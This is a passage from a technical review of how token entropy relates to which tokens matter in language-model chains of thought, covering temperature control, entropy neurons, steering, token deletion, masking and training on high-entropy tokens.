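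| Model and temperature rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compressed, same temperature everywhere | 59.9% |
| Compressed, fixed entropy cutoff | 60.9% |
| Compressed, low temperature for every token in confident steps | 60.6% |
| Compressed, cutoff relative to the step | 62.5% |
| Uncompressed, same temperature everywhere | 65.1% |

The relative cutoff recovered half of the accuracy lost to compression. The fixed cutoff gained only one point, which could be partly due to chance. If the difference between the two cutoffs is real, a token's entropy relative to its surroundings is a better guide to where sharpening helps than its absolute entropy.

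### Learning where randomness helps

The covariance depends on the outcome values, so two positions with identical entropy can have covariances of opposite sign. A rule based only on entropy cannot distinguish them. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that this limitation matters in practice.

In one experiment, a small controller learned to pick one of four temperatures before each token, based on the language model's internal state and the number of tokens left before the length limit. The language model, Qwen3-4B, stayed unchanged, and the controller received a reward only when the final answer was correct. Training skipped positions where one token had a probability above 95%, because these added noise and taught the controller little.

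On MATH, this controller reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for greedy decoding, the best of the four fixed temperatures. A controller given only token entropy reached just 72.0%. Some of the gap comes from access to the remaining token budget, but a controller given the internal state without the budget still reached about 78.0%. The internal state thus contains information beyond entropy about where randomness helps.

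The full controller tended to reduce randomness more at low-entropy positions than at high-entropy ones, which matches the general pattern in the test by Wang and colleagues. But Su and colleagues found no simple rule based on entropy or a token's place in the text that explained what the controller did. Entropy may therefore describe the controller's average tendency reasonably well but do little to explain what it does at individual positions.

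Like the other temperature tests, these results concern average accuracy. The controller could have learned where the model's preferences are wrong, where randomness prevents repetition, or both. It did not have to learn which tokens matter most, because changing the temperature leaves two equally likely tokens equally likely, even when the choice between them is consequential.

### Entropy neurons

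A model can also flatten or sharpen its own next-token distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small group of neurons in the last layer does this. A neuron is a single activation, and its output weights determine the direction in which it changes the model's internal state. These entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had discovered, have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

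To compute logits, the model first normalizes its final internal state by dividing it by a measure of its size, then uses an output matrix to convert the result into one logit per token. Some directions in the state have almost no effect on the matrix's output, about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, so they make the state larger with little direct effect on the logits. Normalization then divides the state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

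For example, suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has a size of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a component of size 4 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total size rises from 3 to 5. Every logit then shrinks to three-fifths of its previous value, which is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67. A 70/30 split between two tokens becomes about 62/38.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablating neurons. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of web text and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the normalization divisor at its original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the change in error, and in some cases nearly all of it. Most of the entropy neurons'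 influence therefore passes through normalization.

Entropy neurons seem to reduce overconfidence. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice in a row, the model's entropy fell sharply during the repetition. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first reading lowered the entropy by up to a further 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron made the model's correct predictions slightly worse but made its confident errors less severe.

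#### How well the ranking survives

If an edit shrinks every logit by the same factor, the ranking of the tokens cannot change. Real entropy neurons only approximate this because the ignored directions still have a very small effect on the logits. In LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of neurons whose ablation changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium had a disproportionately large effect on entropy compared with prediction error.

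Ablating a larger group of neurons can change more than the model's uncertainty. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, changed which source some of its answers came from, with a shift towards copying from the prompt. The transition score, which measures these changes, was only 2.5%, but the overall effect was among the top 1% of those from 100 random sets of other neurons. An experimenter who wants to change only uncertainty therefore has to check the ranking at every edited position, and preferably the ratios between the logits as well.

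#### Using them on chains of thought

Editing an entropy neuron at a single position has an advantage over most internal edits because it can affect later text only through the sampled token. The neuron acts after the last point at which the model stores information in its key-value cache, so the edit cannot influence later positions directly through the internal state.

This advantage also gives the neurons the same limits as temperature. If the edit shrinks all logits by the same factor, its effect on success depends on the covariance of the logits with the outcome values, and an even split between two tokens will not change. The neurons are more useful for studying when a model adjusts its confidence. For example, an experimenter could check whether they become more active before a choice of method than before a choice of wording.

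No published experiment seems to do this on long chains of thought. *INTRYGUE* (2026) applies the method to CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and finds that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowers entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons has almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after the later stages of training. This suggests that reasoning models may have inherited them. It also implies that these neurons do not explain why models become more or less confident during that training.

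### Steering towards an answer

Steering changes more than the spread of the distribution because it pushes the internal state towards a particular outcome. For a given answer, Zur and colleagues collected 500 of Llama-3.2 3B's own responses that ended with it and 500 that ended with something else. They averaged the activations at the same token position in each set, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a steering vector that points from the other answers towards the given one.

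They used the token position and layer where this vector best distinguished the two sets in new responses. In the profit-and-loss problem, that position was around token 200, near the end of the response, where the text probably already contained the answer. To test steering at an earlier token, they added the vector at that token and every later token. They sampled ten continuations and calculated how much more often the chosen answer occurred than without steering.

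Steering success and the answer's probability without steering had an average correlation of 0.64 across four problems, calculated on logarithmic scales. This was slightly higher than the correlation in the profit-and-loss problem alone. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain of the final answer.

The experiment controls the push towards an answer but not the uncertainty, which varies from one position to the next, so it cannot show that uncertainty makes a model steerable. Once Llama has written "loss", a push towards "3% profit" has to overcome the existing text, so steering may succeed less often only because the model has already committed to an answer.

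Some of the correlation could also come from how success is measured. Suppose the vector always multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by four, regardless of how uncertain the model is. The table shows what would happen.

| Probability without steering | Probability with steering | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 10% | 31% | 21 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

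The push is equally strong in every row, but the measured success rises tenfold between 1% and 50%, then falls at 90%, where there is little room for improvement. Comparing changes in log-odds would avoid this problem, but ten continuations are too few to estimate those changes well when the probabilities are small.

Zur and colleagues also chose all four problems because Llama was unsure of the answer. In ten trial responses to each problem, the most common answer came up four to six times. This selection makes changes in uncertainty easy to see, but it leaves out problems where the model is confident from the start. Steering that started earlier also had more tokens to affect, so the time available for steering and the model's commitment to an answer changed together.

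Token entropy could help separate a model's commitment to a method from its uncertainty about the next token. A model may have settled on a method but still be unsure how to phrase the next sentence, or it may be writing a predictable word just before it chooses a method. If steering worked at the predictable word but not during the choice of phrasing, whether the model had already chosen a method would explain steerability better than token entropy does.

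### Corrections triggered by uncertainty

*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses token entropy to decide when to edit the model's internal state. The method compares the entropy at each position with the entropies at the previous 25 positions. If the current entropy is more than four standard deviations above their average, the method pauses and calculates a correction before the model picks the next token.

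The method adds a correction vector to the model's final internal state, just before the output matrix. The vector starts at zero and changes in three small steps, aiming to reduce both the entropy of the next-token distribution and the model's error in predicting the text it has already written. That error is calculated as if the same vector were added at every earlier position. Giving entropy only 5% of the weight worked well. The method discards the vector once the model has picked the token.

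Accuracy rose for all four models on all six sets of problems, compared with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs gained the most, improving from 49.3% to 61.3% on AIME 2024. Qwen3-32B improved from 76.7% to 82.7%. Each of these scores comes from five runs on only 30 problems, so the size of any single gain is uncertain, but the direction was the same in every comparison.

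Mu and colleagues regard the results as evidence that the uncertain tokens are critical. They compare their method with ordinary reasoning, with a method that rewrites finished answers, and with two others that intervene during generation. To support their claim, they would also need to apply the same correction at other positions, and they do not report a comparison with random ones. If correcting an equal number of random positions helped just as much, the gains would come from the correction, not the choice of tokens.

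SLOT, one of the other methods, allows a partial comparison because it calculates a single vector from the question and adds it throughout the response, regardless of the model's uncertainty at each token. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems with greedy decoding.

| Model | No correction | SLOT | Correction at uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 62.6% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
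| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

For two of the models, SLOT achieved nearly the same gain as the selective method without selecting uncertain tokens. For the other two, only the selective method helped noticeably. SLOT also calculates its vector differently, so the selective method's advantage on those two models cannot be attributed to the choice of positions alone.

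The gains don't seem to depend on deliberately lowering uncertainty. When Mu and colleagues removed entropy from the calculation and fitted the vector only to the earlier text, accuracy on 100 MATH problems was still well above the baseline. The vector may have lowered the entropy anyway, because fitting the text and lowering entropy often call for similar changes during the first few steps. But the vector also changes the logits by different amounts, so it can change which token is most likely.

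Greedy decoding lets us distinguish these effects. It always picks the top-ranked token, so an edit that changed the model's certainty but not the ranking would not change any answers. The improvements in the table must therefore come from changes in which token ranked first. In one example, the question gave the sum of the first N positive odd numbers as 121 and asked for N. The uncorrected model wrote "even" and answered a different question. With the correction, it wrote "odd" and found the right answer, 11. The model's uncertainty determined only where the method intervened, and the intervention in effect replaced one token with another.

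## Deleting tokens selected by their entropy

When researchers delete part of a finished chain of thought, the model answers again from the remaining text as it stands, so the experiment measures how much the answer depends on what the text contains. Researchers mostly use deletion to shorten chains of thought, which take a lot of compute to process. If entropy identified the important tokens, it would also identify the ones a model can do without.

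### The procedure

The model solves a problem as usual while software records the entropy at each position. Researchers then rank the tokens or sentences by entropy, keep a fixed fraction with the highest or lowest entropy in their original order, and delete the rest. The model receives the question, the shortened text and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer is". Its output is limited to completing that sentence, so it cannot redo the reasoning in writing.

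Deleting tokens selected by their entropy tests whether the remaining text is sufficient for the answer. Masking a single token tests whether that token is necessary, which can give a different result. If a solution states twice that the width is 6, either copy may be sufficient, and neither is necessary.

The experiment also needs a comparison with random deletion. Suppose we delete half of the tokens, chosen by their entropy, and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy. This result is evidence about entropy only if deleting a random half lowers accuracy more.

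### Opposite claims about which tokens can go

Candussio and colleagues describe a dispute over this question in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They report that Li, Zhong and colleagues removed up to 80% of low-entropy steps, which contained 45% of the tokens, without losing accuracy on 50 problems. Removing random or high-entropy steps reduced accuracy sharply. But Huang, Lu and Zhang found that two Qwen3 models became more accurate on mathematics problems when they deleted high-entropy tokens, and inferred that these tokens add noise.

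Both claims could be true, because one is about steps and the other is about tokens. A step can have high entropy because of one uncertain opening word, even if the calculation after it is nearly certain. Deleting that word and keeping the calculation would be consistent with both claims.

Li, Zhong and colleagues calculate a step's entropy by summing over its tokens, so short steps tend to have low scores. Deleting the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy left 55% of the tokens. If the 80% refers to all steps, the deleted steps averaged 0.56 times the length of the average step, and the remaining steps averaged 2.75 times that length. Deleting 80% of steps at random would leave only about 20% of the tokens. If the random comparison matched the number of steps and not the number of tokens, it therefore deleted far more text, which could explain much of the difference.

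### Sentence deletion in six models

Candussio and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every selection method the same number of tokens and by averaging entropy over each sentence. They used two models each from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss families, with problems from MATH-500, ZebraLogic, three years of AIME, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They had each model write up to eight solutions per problem and discarded any that did not finish within 16,384 tokens.

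They kept between 1% and 90% of each solution and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with the full solution. A relative accuracy of 1 means that shortening the solution did not lower accuracy. The table shows the relative accuracy for random sentences, averaged over this range, and how far above or below it the average was for each of the two entropy rules.

| Model | AIME 2025, random | Keep low entropy | Keep high entropy | ZebraLogic, random | Keep low entropy | Keep high entropy |
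|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.91 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.97 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.87 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.89 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The other four problem sets gave similar results. Across all 36 combinations of model and problem set, keeping low-entropy sentences beat random selection by at most 0.02 and fell short of it by as much as 0.14. Keeping high-entropy sentences beat random selection by at most 0.03 and fell short by up to 0.08. Candussio and colleagues conclude that entropy does not identify the sentences a model needs.

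Entropy can still be informative even though selecting by it didn't beat random selection. Keeping high-entropy sentences was worse than keeping random ones in all 18 combinations of a model and a year of AIME, although the differences were small and the combinations were not independent. On these problems, high-entropy sentences seem to contain slightly less of what the model needs than random ones do, which is the opposite of what Li, Zhong and colleagues found.

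If usefulness rose or fell steadily with entropy, one of the two rules should have done better than random selection. For gpt-oss-20b, both did clearly worse. A random sample includes all kinds of sentences, and that mixture may be more useful than a selection from either extreme. For example, a model may need both the sentence that introduces a variable and the calculation that uses it.

### Token deletion and the role of numbers

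Choosing single tokens produced much larger differences. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the average relative accuracy was 0.82 with low-entropy tokens, 0.49 with random tokens and 0.13 with high-entropy tokens. Candussio and colleagues found an advantage for low-entropy tokens on AIME in four of the six models, but not in the two gpt-oss models.

They suspected that digits were responsible, because digits are both predictable and useful in mathematics. To test this, they kept only numbers in one condition and only low-entropy tokens that were not numbers in another. Removing the numbers from the low-entropy text reduced Qwen3-4B's relative accuracy on AIME 2025 from 0.82 to zero, while keeping only the numbers gave 0.05. The accuracy therefore depended on both the digits and the low-entropy tokens around them.

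One example came from a question about the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). With a tenth of its tokens, chosen for low entropy, the solution was a jumble of digits, operators and letters, but gpt-oss-20b still answered 27. It answered 729 both when the numbers were missing and when only numbers were left, even though the digits 27 appeared several times in the second case. (729 is also a cube and the sum of three consecutive integers, but not the smallest.)

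These results show that the advantage in mathematics depends on numbers, but entropy may still matter once numbers are accounted for. The comparison is uneven because the random selection contained numbers and the low-entropy selection excluded them. A fair control would keep random tokens that are not numbers. Researchers could also compare digits with each other to see whether the low-entropy ones are more useful.

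The results outside mathematics suggest that this would be worth doing. When Candussio and colleagues kept no more than 30% of the text, low-entropy tokens beat random ones on the science questions by 0.11 and 0.15 in the two Qwen3 models, and by 0.16 in both without numbers. On ZebraLogic, they beat random tokens by 0.20 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.09 in gpt-oss-120b, or by 0.21 and 0.11 without numbers, so numbers cannot explain these gains. On each of these two problem sets, the other four models gained at most 0.03, and some did slightly worse than with random tokens. The advantage does not follow a general rule, but it is too strong to say that it appears only in mathematics.

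The way models split numbers into tokens may explain why the gpt-oss models behaved differently on AIME. Qwen3 and Gemma write numbers one digit at a time, while gpt-oss can fit three digits into one token. Keeping a random 30% of tokens preserves a whole three-digit number about 3% of the time if it takes three tokens, but 30% of the time if it takes one. Random deletion would therefore do less damage in gpt-oss, leaving low-entropy selection less room to improve on it. Consistent with this, random selection scored 0.72 on AIME 2025 in gpt-oss-20b but 0.49 in Qwen3-4B.

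The experiment also provides little support for the claim that deleting uncertain tokens improves accuracy. Keeping low-entropy tokens gave higher accuracy than the full solution in 2.5% of the settings, and the 95% confidence interval never lay entirely above the full solution's accuracy.

### Restoring the original internal states

Deleting tokens removes information from the text and also makes the model recompute its internal state at every remaining token. To separate these effects, Candussio and colleagues used activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal state at chosen positions with a state recorded in another run. They ran each model on the full solution, recorded its state at every layer, and inserted these states at the same tokens in the shortened text.

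The table shows how much of the text had to be kept for relative accuracy to reach at least 0.9 on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept | Shortened text only | With the original states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Not reached | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, without numbers | Not reached | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

Patching helped with every selection, including the random one. Numbers improved the most, going from nearly useless to the most efficient selection. On all three years of AIME, patched numbers beat patched random tokens in all six models. On MATH-500 they did so in only three of the six, and on ZebraLogic they were much worse than random tokens in every model.

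The model computed the state at each patched digit while it could still attend to everything before it, including the text that the experimenters later deleted. The state at a "7" near the end of a solution may therefore contain more than the digit itself, such as the result of a long derivation. Patching restores the state route from the causal graph, and its success indicates that the states at digits are enough for the model to produce the answer, but not that the other tokens were unnecessary for creating those states.

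Candussio and colleagues conclude that information is spread across the reasoning, not concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could identify. The random selection supports the claim that it is spread out, because a random third of the patched tokens was enough. But keeping the numbers is also a simple rule, and on AIME it needed only 9% of the text.

#### Punctuation and line breaks

A full stop has little meaning by itself, but a model can use its position to store information about the sentence it ends. In the experiment on cancelled orders described earlier, Li (2026) found that conclusions about a prompt were often stored at punctuation marks and line breaks.

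Candussio and colleagues tested whether such positions are enough by keeping only line breaks or only the ends of sentences, together with their original states. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, relative accuracy was close to zero in nearly every model, far below the result for random tokens. On the science questions, sentence endings did about as well as random tokens in the two gpt-oss models.

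The difference may come from how much a model has to store. Whether an order can be cancelled has two possible answers and a science question has four, but an AIME answer can be any of a thousand integers. The test also put punctuation at a disadvantage, because solutions contain few line breaks and full stops, so keeping only those often left less text than the other selections did. A model that cannot produce the answer from punctuation alone may still need the punctuation. Testing this would require removing the states at punctuation marks and keeping everything else.

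### Restated answers

A finished solution often contains the answer. The model may write "so the total is 28", check the result, and then write "the answer is 28". If either sentence remains after deletion, the model only has to copy the number.

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much this affects deletion experiments. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs and a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Both models solved problems from GSM8K, and the R1-trained model also solved problems from MATH-500. The researchers deleted the boxed final answer, kept a fixed share of the remaining tokens, and asked for the answer again.

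The methods for choosing tokens included surprisal and entropy. Surprisal is −log p for the token the model wrote, and entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens it could have written. The two methods gave almost identical results. The controls were random scattered tokens, a random unbroken block, and the first or last part of the solution.

With only the last quarter of its solutions, the R1-trained model answered 70.6% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 75.5% with full solutions. But the last quarter contained the correct answer in 79% of cases, so the model could often have copied it. A random block of the same length contained the answer in 53% of cases, scattered tokens in 37% and the first quarter in 15%.

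Papamichalis and Ruane then removed every restatement of the correct answer and the final sentence before shortening the solutions. This removal alone, before any shortening, lowered the R1-trained model's accuracy from 75.5% to 41.2% on GSM8K and from 34.2% to 19.9% on MATH-500. The general-purpose model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 49.5%. Between a quarter and a half of the original accuracy therefore depended on the removed text. The next table shows the effect on the R1-trained model when half of the tokens were kept.

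| Text kept (GSM8K) | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing restated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 75.5% | 41.2% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Random unbroken block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| First half | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| High surprisal among content tokens | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| High surprisal among all tokens | 20.2% | 8.3% |

Once the restated answers were gone, no method of scoring tokens beat the random block in any of the five conditions, which combined different models, problem sets and amounts of text. Separating content from connectives had looked very useful at this length, but most of its advantage disappeared too. (It remained large when three-quarters of the tokens survived.)

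The random block, by contrast, did almost as well as the whole solution. Its advantage over scattered tokens suggests that much of the damage from deletion comes from breaking up the text, since a model can use a continuous half of an argument more easily than the same number of scattered words.

The removal relied on matching strings, so paraphrases of the answer may have remained in the text. Deleting the final sentence may also have removed a real step of reasoning. The share of accuracy that came from copying is therefore uncertain. Papamichalis and Ruane also tested only very small models, and larger ones may reconstruct missing steps more easily.

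#### Consequences for the earlier results

Most of the experiments above may be confounded by restated answers, because Papamichalis and Ruane report that none of the earlier compression studies they cite removed restated answers. Those studies include Li, Zhong and colleagues and Candussio and colleagues.

Copying could explain much of the advantage of low-entropy tokens on AIME. After a model has derived an answer such as 408, it usually repeats the number with near certainty. A low-entropy selection therefore tends to keep all the digits of the repeated answer, while a random selection with a 10% chance of keeping each digit preserves a particular three-digit copy once in a thousand times. If copying is the cause, the advantage should be much smaller on ZebraLogic and the science questions, where the answers are not numbers. The results for Qwen3 largely fit this pattern, although copying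 numbers cannot explain the gains outside mathematics.

This explanation would also fit the patching results. The model cannot tell from a bare "408" in a string of digits whether that number is the answer, but it may be able to tell from the number's original internal state. Patching could then work because the model recognizes the answer among the patched numbers, without using the intermediate results. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the patching experiment after removing the restated answers.

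Copying could also help random selection. Suppose five sentences in a solution state the answer, and the experimenter keeps a random 20% of the solution's sentences. At least one of the five will remain about 67% of the time. An entropy rule may keep or delete all five if they have similar entropy. Random selection could then beat both entropy rules even if one of them were better at finding useful reasoning.

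The audit does not settle which explanation is right, because its entropy and surprisal rules kept the uncertain or surprising tokens and so did not test the low-entropy selection that worked well on AIME. The results do not support high-entropy selection either. On GSM8K, even before the restated answers were removed, the R1-trained model scored 19.9% with high-entropy tokens and 38.7% with random ones.

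### Masking one token or span at a time

Masking avoids some of these problems because it leaves nearly all of the text in place. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, researchers replace one token at a time with a padding token, which has no meaning, and measure how the model's distribution over answers changes. Writing P(a) for the probability of answer a before masking and Q(a) for its probability afterwards, the score is:

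I = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

This score, I, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if masking changes nothing. When I is measured in nats, masking can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(I/2), so masking a token with a score of 0.02 can change it by at most ten percentage points.

The researchers compared these scores with the results of a version of Ruan and colleagues' replacement test on 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. In this test, a token in a correct solution is critical if swapping it for the model's second choice makes the answer wrong. At every cutoff they tried, the tokens with the highest masking scores included substantially more critical tokens than the same number of high-entropy tokens did.

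So masking and replacement can agree with each other more than either agrees with entropy. But the replacement test may be biased against entropy, because a confident model's second choice can be nonsense that ruins the solution. The researchers acknowledge that masking has a similar weakness, since models are rarely trained on text with padding in the middle.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, masked whole calculations and sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the model's answer fell. They scored 13,737 spans from solutions to GSM8K problems. Chains of equations made up 28.3% of the most important spans but 2.5% of the least important. Phrases such as "let x denote" were less common among the most important spans (3.7%) than among the least important (10.1%).

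They did not compare these scores with entropy, so the connection is indirect. The spans that mattered most contained many digits and operators, which often have low entropy. Phrases that introduce a variable resemble words such as "suppose" and "define" on the high-entropy list from Qwen3-8B, yet masking them usually did little harm. Longer spans also scored higher, so some of the importance of equation chains may come from their length.

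A high score does not mean that a span is correct. Spans in wrong solutions scored about as high as those in right ones, because a wrong answer can depend on a mistake as much as a right answer depends on a correct step. For 3.5% of spans, often headings or repetitions of the question, masking the span made the model's answer more likely.

One of their examples shows how repetition could affect the scores. In this math problem, Oliver avoids mango at a buffet with 36 dishes, and the answer is that he can eat 28 of them. Masking the calculation of how many dishes contain fresh mango had the largest effect, with a score of 806. Masking the final calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, had the smallest, with a score of 102. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the last step is mechanical once the model has the number of mango dishes. But the next line of the solution also gives the answer as 28, so the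 model may have copied it from there.

#### Removing tokens one after another

Masking tokens separately can miss the importance of anything that appears twice, because the other copy is still there. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, address this by repeatedly deleting the token whose removal does the least harm, recalculating the effect of removing each remaining token after every deletion. This method may delete one copy of a number early, but the other copy then becomes important.

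In 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, rankings from the full text predicted later deletions less well than rankings recalculated as tokens were deleted. A token's importance to the answer therefore depends on which other tokens remain, so no fixed ranking, by entropy or any other measure, can fully describe it.

Equations and mathematical symbols were kept longest, while pronouns and other referring expressions were deleted early. This fits the results for numbers, but part of the pattern may come from how Singh and Hakkani-Tür measure harm. They mainly use the log-probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer together. A token with a probability of 0.1 lowers this total by 2.3 nats, while one with a probability of 0.99 lowers it by only 0.01. Deleting the improbable token removes its penalty, so the measure favors keeping predictable tokens such as digits, even if they don't help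 produce the answer.

They also ran a version that counts only the probability of the answer. Mathematical symbols were still kept longest and referring expressions were still deleted early, but the differences between categories were smaller. So the main measure probably exaggerates the importance of symbols, but it isn't the only reason they appear important.

#### A score that includes entropy

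Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, report that a perturbation analysis supports their method of finding pivotal tokens. The method multiplies two quantities:

score = d × H^κ

Here d measures how far training has moved the next-token distribution from that of a reference model, on a scale from 0 to 1. H is the token entropy divided by its maximum possible value, and κ sets how strongly entropy counts.

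Even if disturbing the highest-scoring tokens does far more damage than disturbing random ones, entropy may not be the reason. With κ = 1, a token with d = 0.5 and H = 0.1 has the same score as one with d = 0.1 and H = 0.5, so the damage could come entirely from tokens where training changed the model most. To measure entropy's contribution, an experimenter would have to disturb equal numbers of tokens chosen by d alone, by H alone, by their product and at random.

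Zhang and colleagues did compare the product with each of its two parts when they used the scores for training, and neither part alone achieved the full gain. This suggests that the parts contain different information, but the comparison tested which tokens matter for training, not which tokens a finished solution depends on.

### Why deletion and replacement can disagree

Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 + 50 writes "17 × 24 = 408" and adds 50 in a later step. After "17 × 24 =", the model may assign 408 a probability of 0.999. If the remaining probability is all on one other number, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. Sampling will almost never produce a different number, so the position has almost no sampling importance. But if someone deletes 408 before the addition, the model has to redo the multiplication without writing it down, and it may fail.

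The number was predictable from the text before it and necessary for the text after it. The table shows how these properties can combine in four typical cases.

| Token | Entropy | Replace it and regenerate the rest | Delete it and keep the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that only the next step needs | Low | Large effect | Large effect |
| A result that the text repeats later | Low | Large effect | Small effect |
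| "Wait" before a successful correction | High | Large effect | Small effect |
| A connecting word with an equivalent alternative | High | Small effect | Small effect |

In the second case, replacing 408 with 418 can spread the mistake to every later step, because the model rewrites those steps. Deleting 408 leaves the later copies of it intact, just as deleting "wait" leaves the corrected result in place. Both measurements can be accurate, because only the replacement measurement includes the effect on later text.

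A token's entropy depends only on the text before it, while the effect of deleting it also depends on the text after it. Two solutions can be identical through the number 408 and then diverge, with one using the number and the other abandoning the calculation. The entropy at 408 is the same in both, but deleting 408 affects them differently.

This also rules out the direct-cause explanation for deletion importance within a given text. Suppose the experimenter had raised the temperature at that position until the probability of 408 fell to 0.5, and the model had drawn it anyway. The finished text and the internal states stored for later positions would be the same, because temperature affects only the draw. Deleting 408 would therefore have the same effect. If entropy and deletion importance are correlated across positions, the cause must be something else that differs between positions, such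 as whether the token is a digit.

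## Training only on uncertain tokens

Replacing or deleting a token changes one response but not the model. A token is important for training if the model has to learn from it to solve more problems. Most of the evidence on this comes from RLVR runs in which researchers let only the most uncertain tokens update the model's weights.

### How a mask restricts the updates

In each round of RLVR, the model writes several responses to the same question and a program checks the answers. Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It calculates an advantage for each response, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight responses are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong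 ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and DAPO discards the group.

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The program checks only the answer, so a token's probability can rise or fall even if the token had no effect on the answer.

Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to the update by a mask, which was one for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and zero for the rest. The masked tokens stay in the text, and the model still uses them to predict later ones. Their probabilities can change too, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

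### The 80/20 result

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, which had no prior reasoning training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table compares training on all tokens with training on only the most uncertain 20%. Each score is the average accuracy over 16 responses per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024, all | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six test sets, all | Six test sets, top 20% |
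|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The mask made little difference to the 8B model but improved the 32B model by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so randomness in sampling the responses alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about three points. The 32B model's gains are well above this, while the 8B model's are well below it. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, but the reported results don't include a measure of that variation.

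Wang and colleagues then changed the fraction of tokens they kept. The 8B model scored about the same with 10%, 20%, 50% or all of its tokens. For the two larger models, 20% worked best. Using 10% lowered their scores a little, and using all the tokens lowered them much more. In the opposite test, they trained the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and it did much worse than when trained on all of them.

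They suggest that uncertain tokens help the model explore different solutions during training. Training on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens kept the model's average entropy higher than the other fractions did, while training on the bottom 80% lowered it sharply. Training on the top 20% also made responses longer, by 24% for the 32B model, 61% for the 14B model and 37% for the 8B model. The extra length could explain part of the gain in accuracy, though the 8B model wrote more without becoming noticeably more accurate.

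The 32B model also did better on programming problems when trained with the mask, even though it had trained on mathematics. Evidence from outside the Qwen family is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems at first and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions by a Qwen model. The mask again beat full training, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because both versions scored very low on AIME 2024.

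### Why uncertain tokens produce larger updates

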